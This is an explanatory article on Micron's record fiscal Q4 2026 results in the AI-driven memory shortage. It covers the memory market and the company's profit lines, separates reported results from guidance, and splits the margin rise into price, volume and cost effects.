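# Micron's record gross margin and profit in the 2026 memory shortage

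## Memory chips, Micron and the terms of a profit statement

On 30 September 2026 the US chipmaker Micron Technology reported the most profitable quarter in its history, with revenue of $54.23 billion and net income of $37.7 billion. The figures are easy to misread because the same announcement included a forecast for the next quarter, and because "profit" can mean any of several lines in a company's accounts.

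Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, makes memory chips for computers, phones and servers. Nearly all of its revenue comes from DRAM, which holds data while processors work on it, and NAND, which stores data until it is needed again.

### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory that holds running programs and the data they are using. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. PC makers, server makers and cloud companies buy the standard type, DDR, while phone makers mostly buy a low-power version, LPDDR. Micron's DRAM sales were $31.3 billion in the quarter to 28 May 2026, which Fortune (2026) put at 76% of the company's total sales.

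NAND flash memory traps charge in insulated cells, so it keeps data without power. It is slower than DRAM and much cheaper per bit. It is used for storage in phones and in solid-state drives (SSDs), which have replaced hard disks in laptops and many servers. According to DRAMeXchange, a price-tracking service of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, demand from phone and PC makers was weak in mid-2026 because more expensive components had raised the price of their devices, but operators of AI servers kept buying SSDs heavily.

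AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they can do arithmetic faster than ordinary DRAM can deliver the numbers. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips, wire them together vertically and place the stack beside the processor, linked to it by a very wide connection. Buyers include Nvidia and AMD, whose processors train and run AI models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). HBM is a type of DRAM, and industry totals for DRAM normally include it. "Conventional DRAM" means all other DRAM.

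AI servers use conventional DRAM and SSDs as well as HBM, so the large cloud companies buy all three. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND together would take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

### Who makes memory

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of revenue, SK hynix, also South Korean, had 28.7% and Micron had 20.6%, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Together they took 87% of the quarter's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue. Counterpoint, another research firm, estimates almost the same shares for the three and puts the Chinese maker CXMT fourth, at 9%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Most of the rest goes to Taiwanese firms such as Nanya, which make older types of chip.

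These are shares of revenue, so they can change even if no one makes more or fewer chips. Micron's DRAM revenue grew 10.4% in that quarter, but its share fell because the whole market grew 24.5%. Counterpoint expected CXMT's share to come under further pressure because its rivals were about to ship HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation of HBM.

HBM has only three significant suppliers, and Micron is the smallest (The Next Web, 2026). NAND revenue is spread across more companies. Samsung led with 29.3% of it in the second quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange. In SemiMedia's ranking for the third quarter of 2025, SK hynix, Japan's Kioxia, Western Digital and Micron followed Samsung. Western Digital's flash business is now a separate company, Sandisk.

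### Why memory sells like a commodity

Industry standards fix the size, voltage and signalling of most memory chips, so a server maker can usually swap a Samsung module for a Micron one. Customers therefore choose largely on price and availability, and no supplier can charge much more than the others for long. The general price level depends on how much memory the industry can make relative to demand.

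HBM fits this description less well. A processor maker tests and approves each supplier's HBM for a particular product, which slows switching between suppliers. Evertiq (2026) observed that contract prices for HBM swing less than those for other DRAM.

Memory supply responds slowly to demand because a factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip. Micron (2026) spent $19.6 billion on property, plant and equipment in the nine months to 28 May, and Counterpoint expects the industry's main new factories to start production only in 2028. When demand jumps, output cannot catch up for a long time, so prices have to rise until some buyers drop out or make do with less. In the third quarter of 2026, the industry's bit shipments (the volume of memory sold, counted in bits of capacity) grew only about 4%, by Counterpoint's estimate, yet DRAM revenue reached almost five times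 its level of a year earlier.

The cost of running a chip factory depends on how many silicon wafers it processes and hardly at all on the price of the finished chips. Between the quarters that ended in February and May 2026, Micron's revenue rose from $23.9 billion to $41.5 billion, while its production costs rose from $6.1 billion to $6.4 billion. All but $0.3 billion of the $17.6 billion in extra revenue became gross profit.

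The same arithmetic hurts profits in a glut. A maker that has already paid for its factory saves little by stopping the machines, so it tends to keep producing as prices fall, which pushes them down further. Micron (2025) reports that only 22 cents of each dollar of its revenue remained after production costs in the fiscal year that ended in August 2024.

Some analysts think this picture is out of date. Counterpoint's Jeongku Choi argues that AI has turned memory from a commodity into a scarce, high-value resource, and that customers now compete to secure supply instead of haggling over price. Buyers did behave this way in 2026, but buyers of any commodity do so in a shortage. A better test of his argument would be whether customers still paid such prices once they could get all the memory they wanted. The Next Web took the more traditional view that memory pricing is cyclical, and attributed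 Micron's margins to shortage as much as to better products.

### Contract prices and spot prices

DRAM has both contract and spot prices. Large customers negotiate a contract price with the manufacturer for a set period, traditionally a month or a quarter. Smaller buyers and traders use the spot market, where they pay the current price for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change within days, but contract prices don't catch up until the next round of talks, so they usually lag in a rising market. The spot market is also much smaller than the contract market, so a dramatic spot price can be a poor guide to what Micron is earning.

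Contract prices also depend on when the contracts are settled. In the last quarter of 2025, Micron's average selling price for DRAM rose about 17%, the smallest rise among the three big makers, while SK hynix's rose around 25%. According to Evertiq, TrendForce said Micron's rise was smaller because it had settled its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals, before prices had climbed as far.

Average selling price is revenue divided by bits shipped, so it changes with the mix of products as well as with their prices. Samsung's rose in the third quarter of 2026 partly because it was shipping more HBM4, which would have lifted the average even if no individual price had changed. Forecasts also depend on which products they include. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM but 15–20% for DRAM including HBM.

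Large buyers were also moving towards multi-year agreements and relying less on the spot market, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. TrendForce estimated that by late 2026, price ceilings in such agreements covered nearly half of procurement volumes. These ceilings limit what a supplier gains if market prices rise further.

### From revenue to net income

A profit statement starts with revenue and subtracts one group of costs after another. For example, a made-up chip firm sells $100 of memory. The chips cost $60 to make, including materials, factory wages, electricity and depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines. Accountants call this $60 the cost of goods sold. The remaining $40 is gross profit, and the gross margin is 40%.

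The firm also spends $15 on research, sales staff and head office. These are operating expenses, and subtracting them leaves operating income of $25, an operating margin of 25%. Interest is subtracted next, but this made-up firm has no debt and so pays none. It then pays $5 in tax, which leaves $20 of net income, the profit that belongs to the shareholders.

In the second case, memory prices double and nothing else changes except the tax bill. The table below compares the two cases with Micron's accounts, scaled down to $100 of revenue, for the quarter to 28 May 2026, the one before the record quarter.

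| | Made-up firm | Made-up firm, prices doubled | Micron, quarter to 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Cost of goods sold | $60 | $60 | $15.40 |
| **Gross profit** | **$40** | **$140** | **$84.60** |
| Operating expenses | $15 | $15 | $4.20 |
| **Operating income** | **$25** | **$125** | **$80.40** |
| Interest and other items | $0 | $0 | $0.30 |
| Tax | $5 | $25 | $12.00 |
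| **Net income** | **$20** | **$100** | **$68.10** |

Doubling the price multiplies the made-up firm's net income by five and raises its gross margin from 40% to 70%. If the price had halved instead, the firm would have taken in $50 for chips that cost $60 to make, losing money even before paying its researchers.

Micron's gross profit that quarter was $35.1 billion and its net income was $28.2 billion. Most of the roughly $7 billion difference was tax. Reporting gross profit simply as "profit" therefore overstates what shareholders earned by roughly 25%.

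Micron's statements label the dollar amount "gross margin" and put the percentage on the line below. In ordinary financial usage, the dollar amount is gross profit and the percentage is gross margin.

Changes in gross margin are also easy to misreport, because the margin is itself a percentage. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Micron's gross margin "rose 56% from the previous quarter", to 74%. Subtracting the two later quarters from Micron's nine-month totals gives a margin of 56% for that previous quarter, so the margin rose from 56% to 74%, a gain of about 18 percentage points.

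### GAAP and adjusted figures

US companies must publish accounts under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). Many, including Micron, also publish an adjusted, non-GAAP version that leaves out items management considers unhelpful for judging the business. Micron excludes stock-based pay, gains and losses from legal settlements and early debt repayment, restructuring costs and write-downs, and the tax effects of all these.

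Micron's GAAP net income for the quarter to 28 May 2026 was $28.24 billion. Micron added back $341 million of stock-based pay, $325 million lost on early debt repayment and $23 million of other items, then subtracted $75 million for tax, which gave an adjusted net income of $28.86 billion. The adjustments raised the gross margin from 84.6% to 84.9%.

People have long disagreed about whether adjusted profit should exclude stock-based pay. No cash leaves the company, but employees receive something of value and existing shareholders end up owning a smaller share of the business. Micron warns that its adjusted figures may not be comparable with other companies'. The choice barely matters at present, because the adjustments have stayed small while profits have soared. It mattered much more in the summer quarter of 2024, when GAAP net income was $887 million and the adjusted figure was about 50%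 higher.

Press reports often mix GAAP and adjusted figures, sometimes without saying so. SiliconANGLE's *Soaring memory chip demand helps Micron quadruple its revenue and crush expectations* (2026) gave earnings of $25.11 a share "before certain costs such as stock compensation", a phrase that marks an adjusted figure; the GAAP figure was $24.67. The best-known numbers from 30 September are also mixed. In 박's (2026) Korean news report, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, the 87.0% gross margin is adjusted and the $37.7 billion net income is GAAP.

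### The fiscal calendar and guidance

Micron's financial year ends on the Thursday nearest the end of August. Fiscal 2025 ended on 28 August 2025 and fiscal 2026 on 3 September 2026, so "fiscal Q4 2026" means the summer of 2026. Fiscal Q1 2027 began on 4 September 2026, well before calendar 2027. Industry rankings mostly use calendar quarters, so a figure for Micron's "third quarter" may cover March–May or July–September, depending on who compiled it.

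Micron's quarters normally last 13 weeks, but the record quarter lasted 14, from 29 May to 3 September. Total revenue was 30.8% higher than in the previous quarter, while average weekly revenue was about 21% higher. The extra week raised the dollar totals but had little effect on the margin, because it added costs along with sales.

Micron publishes its results about four weeks after a quarter closes. In the same release it gives guidance, its forecast for the quarter already under way. The guidance covers revenue, gross margin, operating expenses and earnings per share, in both GAAP and adjusted form and usually with a range for some of them. It does not include gross profit in dollars, which readers can calculate by multiplying the revenue forecast by the margin forecast.

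Guidance can be far off when prices are changing quickly. In September 2025 Micron forecast revenue of $12.5 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus $0.3 billion, and a GAAP gross margin of 50.5%, plus or minus one percentage point. Its later accounts imply revenue of $13.6 billion and a margin of 56%. The adjusted gross margin of 86.25% that circulated after 30 September 2026 is also guidance, for fiscal Q1 2027.

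## Telling the reported results from the forecast

Micron's release of 30 September 2026 gave revenue, gross margin and earnings per share for fiscal Q4 2026, along with estimates of the same three figures for fiscal Q1 2027, which was then in its fourth week. Anyone who copies a number without its label can easily put it in the wrong quarter.

### The reported quarter

Micron's revenue in fiscal Q4 2026 was $54.23 billion. Its adjusted gross margin was 87.0%, according to *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press). That margin implies a gross profit of about $47.2 billion. After $2.57 billion of adjusted operating expenses, adjusted operating income was $44.64 billion. After tax and interest, adjusted net income was $38.40 billion.

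Micron's margins and profits are slightly lower under GAAP, which counts more costs. The GAAP gross margin was 86.8%. 박 gives operating income of $43.75 billion, and dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026) gives net income of $37.70 billion, or $32.87 a share.

| Fiscal Q4 2026, as reported | Adjusted | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $54.2bn | $54.2bn |
| Gross margin | 87.0% | 86.8% |
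| **Gross profit** | **$47.2bn** | **$47.1bn** |
| Operating expenses | $2.6bn | $3.3bn |
| **Operating income** | **$44.6bn** | **$43.8bn** |
| Operating margin | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| Tax, less interest income and other items | $6.2bn | $6.1bn |
| **Net income** | **$38.4bn** | **$37.7bn** |
| Earnings per share | $33.42 | $32.87 |

The gross profit figures in the table are revenue multiplied by each margin, and the GAAP operating expenses are gross profit minus operating income. Both could be off by a few tens of millions of dollars because Micron rounds its margins.

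Micron's adjustments added about $0.9 billion to operating income, up from less than $0.4 billion in the quarter to May. That was only 2% of operating income, so mixing adjusted and unadjusted figures causes a small error. Confusing gross profit with net income causes a much larger one, of more than $9 billion in this quarter.

Operating expenses grew far more slowly than revenue. Research spending rose about 83% from a year earlier to $1.91 billion, while revenue rose 379%. Operating expenses also included $0.5 billion for a patent licence.

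A year earlier, in fiscal Q4 2025, Micron had revenue of $11.32 billion, an adjusted gross margin of 45.7% and GAAP net income of $3.20 billion. Revenue therefore grew to 4.8 times its year-earlier level and net income to 11.8 times. The headline of Wheatley's *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* (2026) understates the revenue increase, probably because the 379% growth rate was mistaken for the ratio of new revenue to old. Revenue that grows by 379% ends up at 479% of its starting level.

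### The full year

Micron reported revenue of $133.19 billion and GAAP net income of $84.97 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $37.38 billion and $8.54 billion in fiscal 2025. Operating income rose from $9.77 billion to $99.34 billion, and the operating margin from 26.1% to 74.6%.

Fiscal Q4 supplied 41% of Micron's fiscal 2026 revenue and 44% of its net income, and the quarter's profit was more than four times that of all of fiscal 2025. The adjusted gross margin for the full year was 81.1%, below Q4's 87.0%, because it includes earlier quarters, when prices had not climbed as far. Both figures are correct for "Micron's 2026 gross margin", so an article that gives one should say which period it covers.

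Scaling the last quarter's average weekly profit to 52 weeks gives an annual rate of about $140 billion. Multiplying the quarter's profit by four gives about $151 billion, which is too high because the quarter had 14 weeks and four such quarters add up to 56. The $140 billion figure is still a projection, because it assumes that prices and volumes stay where they were in the summer of 2026.

### The forecast for fiscal Q1 2027

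For fiscal Q1 2027, Micron forecast:

- revenue of $61.5 billion, plus or minus $1.5 billion
- an adjusted gross margin of about 86.25% (85.95% under GAAP)
- adjusted earnings of $38.15 a share, plus or minus $1.

Micron's first quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from 4 September to 3 December 2026. As of 5 December, Micron had not published its results, which are due later in the month. The latest assessments, such as Equibles' *Micron Technology (MU) Q1 FY27 Earnings Preview and Forecast* of 24 November, are previews.

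The revenue forecast is 13.4% above the record quarter, which had itself grown 30.8% on the one before. Most of the drop in growth is because fiscal Q1 2027 is a week shorter than the record quarter. Average weekly revenue was $3.87 billion in the record quarter, and the forecast implies $4.73 billion, a rise of 22%, after a rise of about 21% in the record quarter.

Micron expected its adjusted gross margin to fall by 0.75 percentage points, which would be the first fall in more than a year.

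### From gross profit to net income

Micron's forecast gives no dollar figure for net income, but readers can work one out, starting from gross profit. At the midpoint of the revenue range, the sum is:

$61.5 billion × 0.8625 = $53.0 billion

The "$53 billion" figure in circulation comes from this calculation, which uses the midpoint of Micron's revenue range. At the same margin, the bottom of the range would give $51.8 billion and the top would give $54.3 billion.

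Subtracting operating expenses of about $2.06 billion would leave operating income of about $51.0 billion. Tax at about 15.5% would be $7.9 billion, leaving roughly $43.1 billion after tax. The drop in operating expenses from the record quarter's $2.57 billion is almost exactly the size of the patent licence fee, which makes sense if that fee was a one-off.

Net income can also be estimated from the earnings forecast. Dividing the record quarter's net income by its earnings per share gives about 1.15 billion shares. Multiplying that by the forecast earnings of $38.15 per share gives net income of about $43.9 billion.

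The two calculations differ by about $0.8 billion, probably because the first leaves out interest income. That income would have to be about $0.9 billion before tax to account for the whole difference. Rounding in the tax rate is unlikely to explain it, because the rate would have to be 14.0% instead of 15.5%.

Micron's balance sheet makes that plausible. On 3 September the company had $73.5 billion in cash and investments and $5.2 billion of debt. At an assumed interest rate of 4% a year, the cash and investments would earn about $0.7 billion a quarter. Micron's adjusted free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and paying for new plant) was $33.2 billion in the record quarter. If Micron generated a similar amount in the autumn and kept most of it, its average balance for the period would have been around $90 billion, enough to earn the missing $0.9 billion at the same rate.

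The reported quarter also has a gap. Taxing its adjusted operating income of $44.64 billion at 15.5% would leave $37.7 billion, about $0.7 billion less than the adjusted net income Micron reported. A recurring item such as interest would produce this pattern. In the quarter to May, by contrast, interest and other items were a small net cost because of the loss on early debt repayment.

The forecast implies net income of roughly $43.9 billion, or between $42.7 billion and $45.0 billion across Micron's range for earnings per share. That would comfortably beat the record set in fiscal Q4 2026 but fall about $9 billion short of $53 billion.

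### How the forecast became a headline

On 1 October the technology site Tom's Hardware published Morales (2026), *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. The rest of the headline reads "record 86.25% gross margin drives over $53 billion in quarterly profit". Micron had just reported a record profit, but neither number comes from those results.

The headline presents a forecast as a result, although more than two months of the quarter remained. It also shortens "gross profit" to "profit", which most readers take to mean net profit. The forecast margin of 86.25% would not be a record, because Micron had reported a margin of 87.0% the day before.

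Micron's net income in fiscal Q4 2026, the right quarter for comparison, was $37.7 billion. The $53 billion figure overstates that by about 41% and is 12% more than the quarter's gross profit.

In the article itself, Morales treats the margin as guidance and the $53 billion as the gross profit it implies, according to the passage quoted the same day in Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). Slashdot, a news-sharing site, also left both figures out of its own headline. The mistake therefore seems to come from condensing the article into a headline, not from the reporting.

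Two checks would have caught the error. A profit of $53 billion on the reported revenue of $54.23 billion would be a margin of 98%, which is inconsistent with a gross margin of 86.25%, and even more so if the profit is after tax. News reports also give Micron's actual margins to one decimal place, such as 84.9% or 87.0%, so 86.25% looks more like the midpoint of a forecast.

### What analysts had expected

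Investors judge results partly against the consensus, an average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and brokers publish. There is no single official consensus, and data firms' averages vary because they survey different analysts on different dates. For the record quarter, 财联社 and *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026), a summary by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., give slightly different consensus figures. Micron (2026) had also published its own forecast in June.

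| Fiscal Q4 2026 | Micron's June forecast | Analysts, per 财联社 | Analysts, per 24/7 Wall St. | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50.0bn ± $1.0bn | $51.49bn | $50.97bn | **$54.23bn** |
| Adjusted gross margin | about 86% | 86.2% | – | **87.0%** |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $31.00 ± $1.00 | $31.83 | $31.35 | **$33.42** |

Revenue beat the two averages of analysts' estimates by 5.3% and 6.4%, and the middle of Micron's own forecast by 8.5%. Analysts had evidently assumed that the forecast was cautious, since their revenue estimates were at or above the top of its range. Micron's record gave them good reason to, as this was the eighth quarter in a row that its earnings per share beat the consensus, by 24/7 Wall St.'s count. The largest surprise was operating cash flow, which was $44.0 billion against an expected $33.9 billion, helped by customers' advance payments.

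Micron's forecast for fiscal Q1 2027 was also well above what analysts expected. 财联社 reports that they expected, on average, revenue of $56.8 billion and earnings of $36.02 a share. 박 cites averages of $57.02 billion and $35.40 from LSEG, a financial-data company. Micron's revenue forecast of $61.5 billion is about 8% above both revenue averages.

Only Micron's gross margin was below analysts' expectations, at 86.25% against 86.7%. The shortfall hardly matters in dollars, because revenue above what analysts expected outweighs it many times over. Micron's figures imply almost $4 billion more gross profit than the $49.2 billion implied by the analysts' figures. The lower margin might still matter to someone who believes that margins are close to their peak.

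The margin may not fall at all, because Micron's forecasts have been too low before. In June it forecast a margin of about 86%, and the actual figure was 87.0%. Its September 2025 forecast was too low by about 5.5 percentage points. Its revenue forecasts on those two occasions were low by between 8% and 9%. If Micron underestimated by as much again, revenue for fiscal Q1 2027 would be close to $67 billion. But prices were rising quickly in both of those quarters, and a forecast made just before prices level off could easily be too high.

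### The share price

Micron published its results after the US stock market had closed. Its shares rose by up to about 2% in after-hours trading, then slipped below their closing price and moved little. They had gained more than 13% after the June results.

A record profit can bring a muted market reaction because share prices depend on what investors expect as well as on what a company has just earned. Micron had told investors in June to expect about $50 billion of revenue. Its shares had already risen 273% since the start of the year, the most of any company in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks. 财联社 attributes the mild response to these high expectations. The lower margin forecast may also have contributed, and one evening of trading is too little to separate the two effects.

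## Splitting the rise in margin into price, volume and cost

Micron's adjusted gross margin rose from 45.7% to 87.0% in four quarters, almost entirely because of higher prices. A memory maker's margin rises when the company charges more for each bit or spends less to make it. Selling more bits helps only indirectly, by spreading factory costs over more bits.

The table below covers the starting quarter and the next four. Production costs are revenue minus adjusted gross profit, so they leave out stock-based pay.

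| Fiscal quarter | Ended | Revenue | Production costs (adjusted) | Gross margin (adjusted) | Net income (GAAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 28 Aug 2025 | $11.32bn | $6.1bn | 45.7% | $3.20bn |
| Q1 2026 | 27 Nov 2025 | $13.64bn | $5.9bn | 56.8% | $5.24bn |
| Q2 2026 | 26 Feb 2026 | $23.86bn | $6.0bn | 74.9% | $13.79bn |
| Q3 2026 | 28 May 2026 | $41.46bn | $6.3bn | 84.9% | $28.24bn |
| Q4 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | $54.23bn | $7.0bn | 87.0% | $37.70bn |

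Production costs were 54% of revenue in the first of these quarters, according to the accounts in Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025), and 13% a year later. Total production costs rose only about 15% over the period, and most of that increase came in the last quarter, which was a week longer than the others. Costs fell by 4% in fiscal Q1 2026 (Micron, 2025).

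Micron reported a gross margin of 74.4% under GAAP and 74.9% on an adjusted basis for fiscal Q2 2026, so the 74% and 75% given in news reports are both correct.

### Price and volume

Revenue growth combines the change in average selling price with the change in the number of bits sold:

revenue growth = (1 + price change) × (1 + volume change) − 1

If prices rise 30% and volume rises 10%, revenue grows 43%. Adding the two percentages gives only 40% because it leaves out the price increase on the extra bits.

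Micron's NAND revenue grew 42% to $14.1 billion in the record quarter. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) puts the price rise at around 30% and the growth in bit shipments at around 10%, which together give revenue growth of about 43%. DRAM revenue grew 27% to $39.8 billion, with prices up in the "high teens" of percent and bit shipments up in the "mid-single digits". Increases of 18% and 5% would give revenue growth of only 24%. To reach 27%, both increases must have been at the top of their ranges or slightly above, for example about 19.5% and 6.5%.

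Micron publishes most of these quarter-over-quarter changes only as ranges. The first three rows below come from finance chief Mark Murphy's remarks in Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). The fourth comes from StorageNewsletter's *Micron Technology* (2026) and the last from Evertiq.

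| Fiscal quarter | DRAM price | DRAM bits | DRAM revenue | NAND price | NAND bits | NAND revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | up low double digits | up low teens | +27% | up high single digits | down mid-single digits | +5% |
| Q1 2026 | up about 20% | up slightly | +20% | up mid-teens | up mid- to high single digits | +22% |
| Q2 2026 | up mid-60s | up mid-single digits | +74% | up high 70s | up low single digits | +82% |
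| Q3 2026 | up low 60s | up low single digits | +67% | up mid-80s | up mid-single digits | +99% |
| Q4 2026 | up high teens | up mid-single digits | +27% | up about 30% | up about 10% | +42% |

DRAM revenue grew 27% in both the first and the last of these quarters. Price and volume contributed about equally to that growth in the summer of 2025, but price contributed about three times as much as volume in the summer of 2026.

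Multiplying the last four rows together, using the midpoint of each range, gives the change over the whole period. DRAM prices rose to about 3.8 times their starting level, while DRAM bits rose about 14%. NAND prices rose to about 4.9 times their starting level, and NAND bits rose about 26%. These estimates reproduce Micron's actual revenue growth to within about 3%, which is as close as ranges this wide allow.

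On those numbers, the extra bits alone would have raised quarterly DRAM revenue from $9.0 billion to about $10.2 billion, and the price rise alone would have raised it to about $34 billion.

Micron's inventories, valued at cost, were $8.4 billion in August 2025 and $8.6 billion in May 2026, so shipments roughly followed production and the extra bits did not come from selling down inventory.

Micron's unit that supplies phone and PC makers was the only one to ship less memory in the record quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The unit's revenue still rose 14%, to the $13.1 billion that 박 reports, so the average price of its memory must have risen by more than 14%.

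### The fourteenth week

The record quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Micron's fiscal year ends on a Thursday, and 52 weeks are 364 days, so every few years the company adds a week to keep the year-end close to the end of August. Micron told investors in September 2025 that fiscal 2026 would have 53 weeks, with the extra week in the fourth quarter.

If sales and costs are spread evenly across the weeks of a quarter, a fourteenth week adds 7.7% to both. Dividing each quarter's totals by its number of weeks removes this effect.

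| Change from fiscal Q3 to Q4 2026 | As reported | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +31% | +21% |
| DRAM revenue | +27% | +18% |
| NAND revenue | +42% | +32% |
| Production costs (adjusted) | +13% | +5% |
| Gross profit (adjusted) | +34% | +25% |
| Net income (GAAP) | +33% | +24% |
| DRAM bits | up mid-single digits | down 1–2% |
| NAND bits | up about 10% | up about 2% |

The correction removes all the growth in DRAM volume. Micron probably shipped slightly fewer DRAM bits per week than in the spring, and the price rise alone would have produced about the same 18% growth in weekly DRAM revenue. Deliveries are not perfectly even, so a fall of 1–2% is within the method's error. But the common description of the quarter as mostly price with some volume overstates the contribution of volume, at least for DRAM.

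The extra week matters less over longer periods. Quarterly revenue was 4.8 times its level in fiscal Q4 2025, or about 4.5 times on a per-week basis. Full-year revenue was 3.56 times its fiscal 2025 level, or 3.50 times on a per-week basis.

The distortion will reverse in fiscal Q4 2027, which should have 13 weeks. If Micron's weekly revenue were the same as in the record quarter, reported revenue for Q4 2027 would be 7% lower.

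### Margin as a ratio of cost to price

Revenue is bits sold times price per bit, and production costs are bits sold times cost per bit. The number of bits cancels out of the gross margin, which leaves:

gross margin = 1 − (cost per bit ÷ price per bit)

At a margin of 45.7%, cost is 54.3% of price, so Micron was selling its memory for 1.84 times what it cost to make. At 87.0%, cost is 13.0% of price, so price is 7.7 times cost. Price therefore rose 4.2-fold relative to cost.

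A fall in cost per bit could have produced part of the 4.2-fold rise, but there is little sign of one. Total production costs rose about 15%, while Micron's output rose 14% in DRAM bits and 26% in NAND bits. We can't simply add the two together, because a NAND bit costs much less to make. But 15% is near the bottom of the range between them, so the average cost of a bit was probably level or slightly down. The 4.2-fold rise also falls between the separate estimates of 3.8-fold for DRAM prices and 4.9-fold for NAND prices, as it should if cost per bit hardly changed.

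A second check is to reprice the record quarter's shipments at summer 2025 prices. They would have brought in roughly $13–14 billion instead of $54.2 billion, and with the same $7.0 billion of costs, the margin would have been between 46% and 49%. Higher average prices therefore account for at least 38 points of the 41-point rise.

A fall in Micron's total production costs accounted for nearly 2 points of the 11-point rise in gross margin in fiscal Q1 2026. If those costs had stayed flat, the margin would have been 55.0%, not 56.8%. Costs rose slightly in the next quarter, so the whole 18-point gain came from higher revenue.

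Murphy's explanations also shifted toward pricing. In September 2025 he put favourable product mix first among the reasons for the latest rise in margin, ahead of DRAM pricing and cost cuts. In December he put pricing first. By March 2026 he was attributing the improvement "primarily" to higher pricing, with mix and costs as smaller contributors.

Product mix is the main weakness in this split, because selling a larger share of expensive products raises the average price even if no product's price changes. Micron said its price increases "included favorable mix" but did not quantify it. The shift in NAND was large. Data-centre products accounted for just over $1 billion of Micron's $2.7 billion of NAND revenue in fiscal Q1 2026. By the record quarter, data-centre SSDs alone accounted for nearly $10 billion of $14.1 billion.

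Even so, product mix is unlikely to explain much of a fourfold rise. The unit that serves phone and PC makers sells neither HBM nor data-centre drives, yet its gross margin went from 36% in fiscal Q4 2025 to 87% in fiscal Q3 2026. That requires a nearly fivefold rise in price relative to cost, compared with 3.6-fold for Micron as a whole over the same three quarters. If a shift towards expensive data-centre products had caused most of the company's rise, the phone and PC unit's ratio of price to cost should have risen less than the company average.

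### Why the margin flattens while profit keeps growing

From fiscal Q1 to Q2 2026, price rose 72% relative to cost, and gross margin rose 18 points. In Q3, price rose another 66% relative to cost, but gross margin rose only 10 points. Gross profit grew by $10.1 billion in Q2 and $17.3 billion in Q3.

Each further price rise adds less to the margin because it can only shrink the share of revenue that still goes on costs. When costs were 54% of revenue, a 1% price rise added about half a percentage point to the margin. At 13%, it adds about an eighth of a point. The effect in dollars has grown with revenue, because a 1% price rise adds 1% of revenue to gross profit. That was $0.11 billion in the summer of 2025 and $0.54 billion a year later.

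So when the margin is already high, it can stay flat even if prices change a lot. The table below starts from the record quarter and changes only the price, holding the number of bits and the cost per bit fixed.

| Change in average price | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $108.5bn | 93.5% | $101.4bn | +115% |
| Up 20% | $65.1bn | 89.2% | $58.0bn | +23% |
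| **No change** | **$54.2bn** | **87.0%** | **$47.2bn** | **–** |
| Down 20% | $43.4bn | 83.8% | $36.3bn | −23% |
| Halves | $27.1bn | 74.0% | $20.1bn | −57% |
| Down 75% | $13.6bn | 48.0% | $6.5bn | −86% |

If prices halved, Micron's gross margin would fall by 13 points to 74%, which would still be high by most companies' standards, but its gross profit would fall by 57%. Operating income would fall further, by about 61%, because research and office costs would not fall with memory prices. Gross profit in dollars is therefore a better measure of a downturn than gross margin, which would understate the decline even after a large fall in prices.

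It would take a 76% fall in prices to bring the margin back to 45.7%. That is the same 4.2-fold change in reverse.

A real slump would not follow the table exactly. Customers might also buy fewer bits, and idle factories would raise the cost of each bit sold. But Micron's multi-year contracts set minimum prices for some of its output.

### Predictable costs and unpredictable prices

Micron's forecasts of revenue and gross margin together imply a forecast of production costs. In December 2025, for example, Micron forecast revenue of $18.7 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 68%, which leaves 32% of revenue, or $6.0 billion, for costs. Comparing all four forecasts for fiscal 2026 with the results shows how far revenue and costs each differed from what Micron expected.

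| Fiscal quarter | Revenue forecast | Revenue result | Difference | Implied cost forecast | Cost result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $12.5bn | $13.6bn | +9% | $6.1bn | $5.9bn |
| Q2 2026 | $18.7bn | $23.9bn | +28% | $6.0bn | $6.0bn |
| Q3 2026 | $33.5bn | $41.5bn | +24% | $6.4bn | $6.3bn |
| Q4 2026 | $50.0bn | $54.2bn | +8% | $7.0bn | $7.0bn |

Micron's costs came within 3% of the implied forecast every time, while its revenue beat the forecast by 8% to 28%. The company either repeatedly underestimated what customers would pay or chose to publish cautious revenue forecasts.

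The forecast for fiscal Q1 2027, revenue of $61.5 billion at a gross margin of 86.25%, implies production costs of about $8.5 billion. That would be 20% more than in the record quarter and, because the new quarter is a week shorter, about 29% more per week. No other quarter in the series has had a cost increase close to that size.

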